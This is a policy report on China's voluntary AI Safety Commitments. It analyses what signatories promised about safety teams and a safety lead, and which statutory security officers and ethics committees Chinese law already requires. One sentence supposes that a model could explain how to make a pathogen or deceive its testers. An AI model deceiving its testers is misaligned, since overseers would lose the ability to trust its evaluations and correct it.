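# Safety teams and responsible officers under China's AI Safety Commitments

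## What the December 2024 commitments are and who signed them

The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, or "the Commitments") are a voluntary pledge by Chinese companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence. Seventeen firms signed in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the start-up DeepSeek, and five more had joined by July 2025. In the first of the pledge's six points, Commitment I, signatories promise to set up a safety team and designate a leader responsible for AI safety. In principle, outsiders can check this more easily than most safety promises, because a company either has a safety team and a designated leader or does not.

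The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the Commitments. A ministry and its think tank back the alliance, which gives the Commitments much of their weight.

### Who runs the pledge

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees China's telecommunications, electronics and software industries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, advises on policy, helps write technical standards and tests AI systems. According to *Translation* (2019), published by the US think tank New America, a group of institutions led by CAICT launched AIIA in October 2017. New America thought the alliance looked "pseudo-official". By mid-2019 it had more than 250 regular members, more than 125 council members and 29 council vice-chairs. The vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent,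 Huawei and the security firm 360, all of which later signed the Commitments.

CAICT also serves as AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to the announcement of *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). That framework is a revision of the pledge by CnAISDA, a network of research institutions that includes CAICT. GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026) reports that a deputy director from MIIT's science and technology department set out the ministry's priorities to AIIA's members in February 2026.

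CAICT says in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it researched and drafted the Commitments and released them through the alliance. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their help. CAICT therefore works alongside these companies while also following up on their commitments.

### What "voluntary" means here

A company that breaks the Commitments faces no penalty under them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes the lack of binding enforcement. The signatories accept only "the oversight of all stakeholders", which gives no particular person or body the power to act.

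Signatories also face other pressures to keep their promises. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight because industry initiatives in China usually align closely with government priorities. CAICT asked the signatories to report on implementation by mid-March 2025, which Concordia AI took as a sign of serious intent. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for AI risk management, including how companies organise themselves for it. A signatory that ignores CAICT's requests is therefore ignoring a body that helps write standards it may later have to meet. It is hard to know from outside how much these pressures influence any given company.

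*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, signatories will probably do what an institute close to the ministry asks of them, and may well do no more.

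### The 2019 precedent

AIIA published an earlier pledge, the draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from its members and the public for a month. "Self-discipline" (自律) is the usual Chinese term for rules that an industry sets for itself, often with official encouragement. The draft that New America translated has eighteen short articles, most of them principles: AI should be human-centred, fair, controllable, explainable and respectful of privacy.

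In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and produced the Joint Pledge. According to Singer, those recommendations became the foundation for China's binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The draft pledge alone probably could not have done that, because its articles are too general to serve as rules. More plausibly, the alliance gave officials and companies a place to work out positions that regulators later took up. If so, companies have some reason to treat the Commitments as a sign of future obligations, though this is only one precedent.

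The older text called for ethical reviews and for clear responsibilities, so that the responsible party could be found when harm occurs. Unlike Commitment I, it did not call on companies to create a safety unit or name a person in charge.

### The six commitments

In the English text of China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), signatories promise to do the following:

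- **Commitment I:** set up safety teams, designate a responsible leader and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
- **Commitment II:** test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- **Commitment III:** protect training data against poisoning, and protect business secrets and users' data through encryption and access controls.
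- **Commitment IV:** monitor the software and hardware on which AI systems run, test them for vulnerabilities and prepare for incidents.
- **Commitment V:** disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- **Commitment VI:** research the risks of frontier applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which developers from several countries made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Singer finds some of the language identical and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds of intolerable risk and what a developer will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source releases.

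Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both the December 2024 commitments and the earlier Seoul commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), none of the three had published the safety framework that the Seoul commitments require as of November 2025, and neither had several signatories outside China.

### The seventeen signatories

The table gives each legal entity's name as it appears in the English copy of the Commitments in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

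| Familiar name | Legal entity that signed | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Model start-up |
| DeepSeek | Beijing "DeepQuest" AI Basic Technology Research | Model start-up |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | Model start-up |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | Model start-up |
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | E-commerce, cloud and AI models |
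| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | ByteDance's cloud arm |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Social media, games and cloud |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Search and AI models |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | Payments and finance |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Telecom equipment, chips and cloud |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Speech recognition and AI models |
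| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Computer vision and AI models |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Computer vision |
| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | AI software for businesses |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Cybersecurity |
| China Telecom | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | AI subsidiary of a state telecom operator |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | State telecom operator |

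"DeepQuest" is a mistranslation of DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索, which means roughly "to seek deeply". The translator rendered it literally instead of using the company's English name, so a search of that copy for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. The copy's date, 1 December 2024, also looks unreliable and may just stand for the month. Concordia AI gives 24 December.

Judging whether a company has fulfilled the commitments depends on which legal entity signed. Huawei, Ant and China Mobile signed through a main or parent company. ByteDance signed only through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, and China Telecom only through its AI subsidiary. Read strictly, Commitment I requires a safety team at Volcano Engine but not elsewhere in ByteDance. A group-level team would still be good evidence of fulfilment if its work covers the cloud business, but an outsider has to establish that it does.

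The most notable developer that did not sign is Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models. China Daily's coverage of the International AI Safety Report 2026 names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as Chinese developers whose open-weight models, which anyone can download, have narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. All but Moonshot signed the Commitments. StepFun, another model start-up, did not sign either, although one of its co-founders signed a July 2025 statement by leading scientists that called for safety assurance from frontier developers. Neither start-up joined later.

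### The July 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT led the release of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework), joined by representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second MIIT think tank. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the release. Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks had formed CnAISDA that February as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

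The 2025 Framework has seven points. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an account of the conference, reports that the first five stayed the same, so the promise of a team and a responsible leader carried over. The sixth point adds a promise to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and drops its references to agents and robots. A new seventh point commits companies to international cooperation on safety and to public education about AI.

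Around the same time, CAICT and AIIA opened a website for the pledge, with a list of signatories and a summary of company practices. The list included five new companies: the phone makers Honor and vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Qi An Xin and Sangfor. These additions did little to close the gap among frontier model developers.

It is unclear whether the five newcomers and the original seventeen have formally accepted the seventh point. CnAISDA's members launched the 2025 Framework, and its published text has no company signatures. But CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to put the framework into practice, which suggests that it regards them as covered. This uncertainty does not affect Commitment I.

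### Did DeepSeek drop out?

This missing list of signatures probably explains a disagreement about DeepSeek. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists DeepSeek as a December 2024 signatory but describes it as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If true, this would suggest that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, had backed away from its promise within seven months.

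The evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not withdraw. The commentary cites no list of signatories for a second round, and the 2025 Framework doesn't contain one, so DeepSeek is no more absent from it than Alibaba or Tencent. The CAICT and AIIA website does have a list, which Concordia AI described in July 2025 as showing five firms "joining the original group of 17", with no mention of a withdrawal. CAICT put the total at 22 in January 2026, which matches those figures. If DeepSeek had left, the total would have been 21, unless another firm had replaced it.

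The commentary may refer to the July 2025 disclosure of safety practices rather than the signing. CAICT reports that 18 companies made disclosures, fewer than the 22 that had signed, and its text does not list the 18. A firm could have skipped the disclosure and remained a signatory. DeepSeek therefore counts as one of the seventeen, and the promise in Commitment I applies to it.

### Changes in 2026

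CAICT's figure of 22 is the latest official public count. Some newer publications still give the original number. According to China Daily's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 refers to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, the public record contains no revision after the 2025 Framework and no announcement of another signatory, although CAICT could have added a name to its website without announcing it.

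The Commitments are easy to confuse with a newer self-discipline convention on how AI agents handle personal information. Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reports that 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan, became the convention's first signatories at the China Internet Conference in July 2026. The convention is a separate document, and signing it does not make Meituan a party to the Commitments.

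## What a signatory promised about teams and a responsible leader

Commitment I sets out five duties in a heading and two sentences. A signatory promises to have a safety team or structure, to designate a safety lead, to set risk baselines, to take precautions with open-source releases, and to manage risk across a system's life cycle under clear procedures. The first two duties concern people and posts, and the other three describe much of the work those people would do.

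The table follows the order of the Chinese text, which comes from the 2025 Framework as CAICT published it. The English is a literal translation, not the official one. The July 2025 revision left this commitment unchanged, so the wording should be very close to what the seventeen companies signed in December 2024.

| Chinese text | Literal English | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 设置安全团队或组织架构 | Set up a safety team or organisational structure | Heading |
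| 构建安全风险管理机制 | Build a mechanism for managing safety risks | Heading |
| 内部设有专业团队负责开展人工智能风险评估、安全治理等工作 | Have a specialist team inside the company that handles AI risk assessment, safety governance and similar work | Safety team |
| 明确安全负责人 | Make clear who the safety lead is | Safety lead |
| 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线 | Take the initiative in setting safety risk baselines that fit actual needs | Risk baselines |
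| 开源时采取相应的安全措施 | Take corresponding safety measures when releasing open source | Open-source safeguards |
| 开展贯穿人工智能开发部署全生命周期的风险管理 | Manage risk across the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment | Life-cycle risk management |
| 明确风险识别和应对流程及措施 | Make clear the procedures and measures for identifying and responding to risks | Life-cycle risk management |

### Does a committee count as a team?

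The heading allows either a team or an organisational structure (组织架构), which could be a committee that meets every few months or just a reporting line between existing departments. In the sentence that follows, the only option is a specialist team.

On a strict reading, the heading is only a summary and every signatory needs a team. On a lenient reading, the choice in the heading still applies, and a committee with a defined role in AI risk is enough. The strict reading fits the text better because the second sentence is more specific. Still, a company with only a committee could cite the heading in good faith, so it would be hard to accuse it of a clear breach.

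In the Chinese text, signatories promise to "have" or "have in place" (设有) specialised teams, while the official English says "establish", which suggests new teams. A company that already had a suitable team in December 2024 therefore did not need to create one, and a company without one could add AI to an existing unit's duties and rename the unit. One team is enough, despite the English plural, because Chinese nouns do not mark number.

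In its January 2026 report, CAICT recommends that companies bring in-house experts together in a specialist team, because AI governance draws on knowledge of algorithms, data and ethics. It cites IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, which combines specialists in privacy, law, IT and security, as one model. A signatory might be able to follow this advice without hiring anyone.

A team's work is a better test of whether a company has kept this promise than the date the team was formed. The text lists AI risk assessment and safety governance, then leaves the list open with 等 ("and similar"). A unit that does neither is hard to defend as the promised team. Commitment II separately calls for specialists to test models before release, which overlaps with risk assessment. One unit could fulfill both promises, but a company that discloses only a group of testers has not shown who handles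 governance.

### "Safety" and "security" are the same word

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually suggests preventing harm from the system itself, while "security" suggests protecting it from attackers. 安全 can also refer to data security and the control of prohibited content. A 安全团队 (safety or security team) could therefore study dangerous model capabilities or defend the company's servers.

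This ambiguity explains nearly all the differences between the two English versions of Commitment I. The December 2024 version, in the AGORA copy of the China AI Industry Alliance text, refers to "safety teams", "safety risk baselines" and "safety measures" for open-source projects. The July 2025 version replaces "safety" with "security and safety" in each of these phrases. It also changes "safety governance" to "safety, security and governance" and adds a missing article before "leader". The revision does not add or remove any duties.

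The change is probably in the translation rather than the policy, because the Chinese titles of both documents use the same word, 安全, and the English of Commitment V kept its original "safety and security". Still, the newer English version makes it easier for a company to present a security department to English readers as its safety team.

That would satisfy the promise only if the department works on AI risks. The text refers specifically to *AI* risk assessment, and CAICT doubts that companies' existing systems for managing information, network and data security can handle AI. For example, it says data-security rules often fail to cover where training data comes from and how developers clean it. CAICT drafted the Commitments, so its doubts are good evidence that the drafters wanted more than a renamed cybersecurity team. A security team with an explicit AI remit could satisfy the promise,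 and many companies may well organise the work this way.

### What it means to designate a leader

The clause on the safety lead requires less than the official English suggests. "Leader" sounds more important than 负责人, which means "person in charge" and which companies use for the head of a small project as well as for a senior executive. The verb, 明确, means to make clear or specify. A company can do that in an internal notice, so it may truthfully claim to have a safety lead even if outsiders cannot identify that person.

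The official English also describes the leader as responsible for *AI* safety and security, whereas the Chinese clause has only 安全负责人, "safety lead". Chinese law already requires many companies to appoint officers for network security or data protection, and a signatory might name one of them as its safety lead. But the first half of the sentence is about AI risk assessment, so the natural reading is that the lead is in charge of that work. The same person can hold both posts as long as the company has actually given them responsibility for AI.

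The text also does not make clear how the lead relates to the team. The lead might manage the team, or might be a vice-president who receives reports from it and ten other departments. Both arrangements fit the wording, but they would work very differently when the team wants to delay a product.

### Baselines, open-source releases and procedures

Signatories promise baselines (基线), or minimum standards, that "fit actual needs" ("realistic" in the official translation). Under either wording, each company sets its own baselines. It does not have to publish them or explain what it will do with a model that falls below them.

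CAICT's report advises developers to set criteria for how much AI risk they will accept, and gives two very different examples. Alibaba sets compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by their potential for severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. A signatory could therefore have a baseline for prohibited content without one for dangerous capabilities, and still claim to have kept this part of the promise.

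The clause on open source matters because several signatories publish their models' weights, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. But signatories promise only "corresponding" measures, which might mean extra testing before release, a licence that forbids certain uses, or a warning in the documentation. The clause does not apply to a company that releases no open-source models.

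Life-cycle risk management is the broadest of the five duties. It covers development through deployment, so a single check before launch is not enough. A company can hardly make its procedures clear to staff without writing them down, though the text does not use the word "written". CAICT recommends formal policy documents that management reviews and issues. It also suggests an impact assessment when a project begins and a new risk assessment when a system changes substantially. These recommendations date from 2026 and are not part of what the companies signed in 2024, but they give a reasonable idea of what a serious effort would include.

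### What the text leaves out

Commitment I sets no deadline, so a signatory that had no team in January 2025 was not in breach and, strictly speaking, would not be at any later date. CAICT's request for progress reports by mid-March 2025 suggests that it expected some action within months. Still having no team two years after signing would be hard to justify, even if the wording permits it.

The text also does not mention seniority, staffing, budget or independence. A two-person team inside the department that builds the models would satisfy the wording. The safety lead need not sit on the board or report to the chief executive, and may also run the product whose risks the team assesses.

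Most importantly, the commitments give no one the power to stop a release. Signatories do not promise to withhold a model that fails the tests in Commitment II, or to give the safety lead a veto or even a right to object. A company could set up a competent team, ignore its advice every time, and still comply with Commitment I.

A voluntary pledge can be more specific than Commitment I. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several American technology companies signed a White House accord on frontier AI. According to China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), the accord calls for an internal team to keep safety controls working and correct problems, independent outside reviewers to assess those controls, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes what the reviewers find. The accord has no legal penalties either, and signing it does not prove that a company will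 comply. But an outsider can check whether the board committee exists, while Commitment I offers no comparable test of independence.

### Does the company have to tell the public?

Commitment I does not require publication. The only basis for expecting it is Commitment V, on transparency, whose Chinese wording is weaker on this point than it first appears.

In the Chinese text that CAICT released, signatories promise to disclose a model's functions, suitable uses and limitations "publicly" (公开), and to disclose possible risks "to the public" (向公众). For safety governance measures, they promise only to disclose "proactively" (主动) and to improve transparency towards stakeholders (利益攸关方). This difference is harder to see in the official English version, which omits "publicly" from the sentence about functions and limitations. Stakeholders might include regulators, business customers or CAICT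 itself, so a company that described its safety team only to CAICT could argue that it had kept its promise.

That argument is possible but not very convincing. In the preamble, signatories accept oversight by "all sectors of society" (社会各界), and the public cannot oversee arrangements it never hears about. CAICT also lists the organisation of safety teams among the practices companies disclosed in July 2025, so it evidently considers the subject suitable for disclosure. The better reading is that outsiders should be able to learn that a team exists and roughly what it does.

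Commitment V is hard to read as a promise to name the safety lead, because a company can describe its governance measures without naming anyone. A name lets outsiders check the person's rank and other duties, but a missing name does not show that the post is empty.

### How the Seoul commitments differ

Singer counts building organisational structures among the promises shared by the Chinese and Seoul texts. But in the sixth Seoul commitment, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" and to keep their internal accountability and governance frameworks under review. They do not promise a safety team or a single responsible leader. A developer could spread the work across several departments and comply with Seoul, but not with a strict reading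 of Commitment I.

The Seoul text is more demanding than Commitment I on resources. Its word "sufficient" is vague, but it gives outsiders a basis for asking whether a team has enough people and computing power for its task, which Commitment I does not.

Under the Seoul commitments, developers also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep severe risks below thresholds they set in advance. The text does not specify who makes that decision, and it gives no safety officer a veto. But a company that takes the promise seriously has to give someone the authority to halt a model, whereas a signatory of the Chinese text can comply without doing so.

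The two texts also differ on publication. Seoul signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, including the one on roles and resources. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. This promise is a much firmer basis for asking about a safety team than Commitment V, although it covers only frontier models (highly capable general-purpose systems). The Chinese text has no such limit and applies equally to a company that mainly sells facial recognition.

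Three Chinese companies have made the Seoul promises. Zhipu was among the original sixteen signatories in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. In January 2025, Singer had described Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory, and older copies of the list also omit MiniMax and 01.AI.

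Those four additions brought the total to twenty, the same count as in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Outsiders can therefore cite the stronger Seoul wording on roles and disclosure when questioning Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. But that survey, updated in December 2025, still listed no published safety policy from any of the three that outsiders could check for answers. The other fourteen companies that signed in December 2024 have made only the Chinese promise.

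### The later pledges on AI agents

Later pledges cover AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and other tools on their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that AIIA led a set of agent safety commitments, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026. The newsletter neither names the companies nor describes the clauses, so it does not show whether the signatories promised new posts or teams, or whether anyone strengthened Commitment I.

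More is known about the later Agent Development Self-Discipline Convention (智能体发展自律公约), which CAICT and 19 other organisations launched at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and 360 among these organisations, and all six also signed the Commitments.

Of the convention's eight measures, the one on safety covers risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. A company could install these technical systems without creating a post. Another measure calls for sound "governance mechanisms" (治理机制), a phrase too general to show whether it includes responsible staff. Commitment I remains the clearest promise these companies have made about who is in charge of AI safety.

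### Questions to put to a signatory

A reader can ask the following questions of any of the seventeen companies. If the public record has no information on a question, the answer is "unknown", not "no".

On the team and the leader in Commitment I:

- Does the company have a unit whose stated work includes AI risk assessment or safety governance?
- Does that unit's work cover the legal entity that signed?
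- Has the company designated a person as responsible for AI safety, and not only for network or data security?

On the rest of Commitment I:

- Has the company set safety baselines for its AI systems?
- If it releases open-source models, does it take specific safety measures when it does so?
- Does it have procedures for identifying and responding to risks during both development and deployment?

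On disclosure under Commitment V:

- Has the company told the public that its safety team exists and what the team does?

On matters that the Commitments leave open, where a "no" breaks no promise:

- Has the company published the name or job title of its safety lead?
- Does the safety lead report to someone outside the business that builds or sells the AI?
- Can the safety lead or the team stop a release?

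## Safety posts that Chinese law already required

Before the Commitments existed, Chinese law required large technology companies to put people in charge of network security, data security and personal information protection. Companies doing sensitive AI research also had to set up ethics committees. If a signatory presents one of these posts or committees as its safety lead or team, that is weak evidence that the Commitments changed anything, because the law already required it.

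The company may still have kept its promise, because a statutory responsible person (an officer the law requires it to appoint) can be the safety lead if the job really includes AI risk. Evidence that the pledge had an effect would be a post covering AI that was created after December 2024 and that no law required. The date alone is not enough, since several legal duties took effect after the signing.

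### The network security officer

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to designate someone responsible for network security. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the term should include all seventeen signatories. The duty dates from 2017, and an amended version of the law, with higher fines and a new article on AI, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

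The Chinese wording in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* is 确定网络安全负责人, "determine the person responsible for network security". Without 网络 ("network"), the title is 安全负责人, the same as in Commitment I.

The law sets out the company's duties but lets the company define the officer's job. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, operators must write internal security rules, guard against viruses and intrusions, and keep network logs for at least six months. They must also back up and encrypt important data and prepare for emergencies.

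Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major telecom and financial systems, must also have a specialised security management body and run background checks on the people in charge of it. A 2021 State Council regulation requires them to fund this body and include its staff in decisions about cybersecurity and information technology. China Mobile is very likely such an operator and Ant may be one, but the government does not publish a full list.

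A company's first failure can bring a warning and a fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000. If the company refuses to correct the problem or harm results, the fine rises to between RMB 50,000 and 500,000, and the managers and staff directly responsible pay RMB 10,000 to 100,000 each. In the worst cases, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the maximum is RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) for the company and RMB 1 million for an individual. Fang Yu notes in a commentary on the amendment that the previous maximum for critical infrastructure operators was RMB 1 million.

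This officer is responsible for the network security of AI systems, which covers threats such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack that takes a chatbot offline. A model can explain how to make a pathogen or deceive its testers without any intrusion or leak, and Article 23 does not require anyone to assess that risk. The new AI article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but Concordia AI concludes in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the article creates no binding obligations for developers.

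### The data security officer

Since September 2021, Article 27 of the Data Security Law has required companies that handle "important data" to designate a data security officer and a management body. Important data is, broadly, data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The Chinese verb for "designate" here, 明确 ("make clear"), is also used in Commitment I, which suggests that the pledge's drafters borrowed familiar legal wording.

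The State Council published the more detailed Network Data Security Management Regulations in September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025, about a week after the signing. Article 30 requires the officer to belong to the company's management and have relevant expertise and experience, and it entitles the officer to report directly to the authorities. The management body writes the rules and emergency plans, organises risk assessments and drills, and handles complaints. Commitment I has no comparable requirements on seniority or access to regulators.

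The regulations extend these duties to any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people. The large consumer platforms among the signatories almost certainly pass that threshold. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a smaller firm such as 4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses, handles that many people's data.

Under the Data Security Law, a company that fails to appoint the officer or the body faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000, and the individuals responsible face fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. If the company refuses to comply or a serious leak follows, its fine can reach RMB 2 million and an individual's RMB 200,000. Regulators can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

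The data security officer's remit covers more AI work than the network security officer's. Article 19 of the 2024 regulations tells providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data, and a data security officer would naturally handle poisoned or leaked datasets. But a model trained on lawful, well-protected data can still be dangerous, and nothing in these rules makes the officer responsible for finding out whether it is.

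### The personal information protection officer

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a third officer. Under Article 52, a company that handles personal information above a certain volume must appoint someone to supervise how it uses and protects that information. The law left the threshold to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, which set it at one million people in its rules on compliance audits, in force since May 2025.

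The company must publish the officer's contact details and give the regulator the officer's name. In July 2025, CAC told companies that had already passed the threshold to submit this information by 29 August. A signatory that appointed such an officer in mid-2025 was therefore probably responding to the regulator, even though the appointment came after the pledge.

This law has the heaviest penalties of the three. A company that refuses to correct an ordinary violation can be fined up to RMB 1 million. For serious violations, the maximum fine is RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Individuals can be fined up to RMB 1 million and barred for a period from serving as directors, senior managers or personal information protection officers.

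The officer's work covers AI only where personal information is involved. Under Article 55, a company must assess the impact on individuals before it uses their information for automated decisions. This could apply to an AI system that screens loan applicants. The officer might also examine whether a chatbot reveals personal details from its training data. A chatbot that helps a user plan a cyberattack is outside the officer's remit unless personal information is involved.

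A company could give all three posts to one person and still have nobody responsible for assessing what its models can do. CAICT considers this assessment harder than testing conventional network and data security.

### What the rules on algorithms and generative AI require

The rules on algorithms come closer to Commitment I. In September 2021, CAC and eight other bodies issued guiding opinions that called on companies to set up a system of responsibility for algorithm safety and improve the "organisational structure" for managing it. That was more than three years before the signatories promised a "safety team or organisational structure".

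Binding rules followed in March 2022, when the provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. Article 7 requires providers to have internal systems for reviewing algorithms, conducting ethics reviews, protecting data and responding to incidents. Providers must also employ specialist staff in proportion to the size of the service. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can face a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 and an order to stop updating its content. The 2023 provisions on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, require similar management systems.

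Neither set of provisions explicitly creates the post of safety lead. But *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, explains that both require a service to file its algorithms with the regulator if it can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing paperwork appears to go further than the provisions, because in its template CAC asks companies to describe their dedicated algorithm safety body, including the person in charge. A signatory that had filed an algorithm before December 2024 had therefore probably already told the regulator about such a person.

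The 2023 interim measures on generative AI make a provider responsible for the content its service produces. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion. They also set rules for training data and the people who label it. They do not require a specific officer or team, although few companies could do this work without assigning staff to it.

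Most of these duties apply to services that the public uses. The same issue of AI Safety in China describes an article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, including Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing. They observe that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. Commitment I covers development, deployment and open-source releases, so it applies to work that these rules largely do not cover.

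In September 2025, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released practice guidelines on AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, they call for incident response teams, escalation procedures, training and drills. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on models, and mention frontier risks only briefly. An incident response team could be part of a safety team, but a company that has only an incident response team may have nobody assessing a model before release.

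### Ethics committees under the 2023 measures

An ethics committee is the legal body most likely to be taken for the "organisational structure" in Commitment I. The science ministry, MIIT and eight other bodies issued the general rules on ethics reviews in 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 December that year, a year before the pledge. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates them.

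Article 4 requires an organisation working in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI to set up a committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not define these areas, but an appendix lists seven activities that need a second review by outside experts. Two are clearly relevant to AI companies: models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness, and highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with safety or health risks. A third concerns systems that combine humans and machines. A developer with a popular public chatbot would find it hard to argue that none of its work is sensitive.

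The committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. The company must provide staff, office space and money, and ensure that the committee can work independently. A researcher whose project may pose ethical risks submits a plan with a risk assessment, and the committee normally decides within 30 days.

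At least five committee members must attend an ordinary review meeting, and a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. If five attend, approval takes four votes, so two members can block it. The committee can require changes to a project or reject it. It also reviews approved projects, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or terminate them, whereas Commitment I gives no one the power to stop work.

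A company must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up and submit a report by 31 March each year. Enforcement is less clear. The measures list violations such as faking an approval, starting work without one and obstructing a review, but they cover failure to set up a committee only under a general clause on other violations. For penalties, they refer to other laws.

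### The April 2026 measures for AI

In August 2025, MIIT published draft ethics rules specifically for AI, and in April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final version. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that, under the draft, institutions were to set up committees only "where conditions permit". The final text dropped that phrase.

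Article 9 of China's new AI ethics review rules requires committees "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which limits the duty to sensitive research. Under Article 12, organisations without a committee must hire an outside service centre to review their projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation of the rules, reads the duty too broadly when it concludes that all companies engaged in AI development must now have a committee. The major model developers probably need their own committees, but the lack of one at a smaller signatory would not by itself prove a violation.

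Committees must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether a system can withstand extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. This review is much closer to AI risk assessment than anything the three statutory officers must do.

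Three types of project need a second review by outside experts, and they closely match the AI-related items in the 2023 appendix. 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, reports that centrally owned state enterprises apply to the ministry in charge of their industry, while other companies apply to local authorities. The experts respond within 30 days. The company's committee or service centre then makes the final decision and must check these projects again at least every six months.

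The second review may be unnecessary, however, if a project already goes through registration, filing or approval under the algorithm or generative AI rules and that process covers ethics. Many public chatbots could qualify for this exception, which would leave the company's own committee as their main ethics reviewer.

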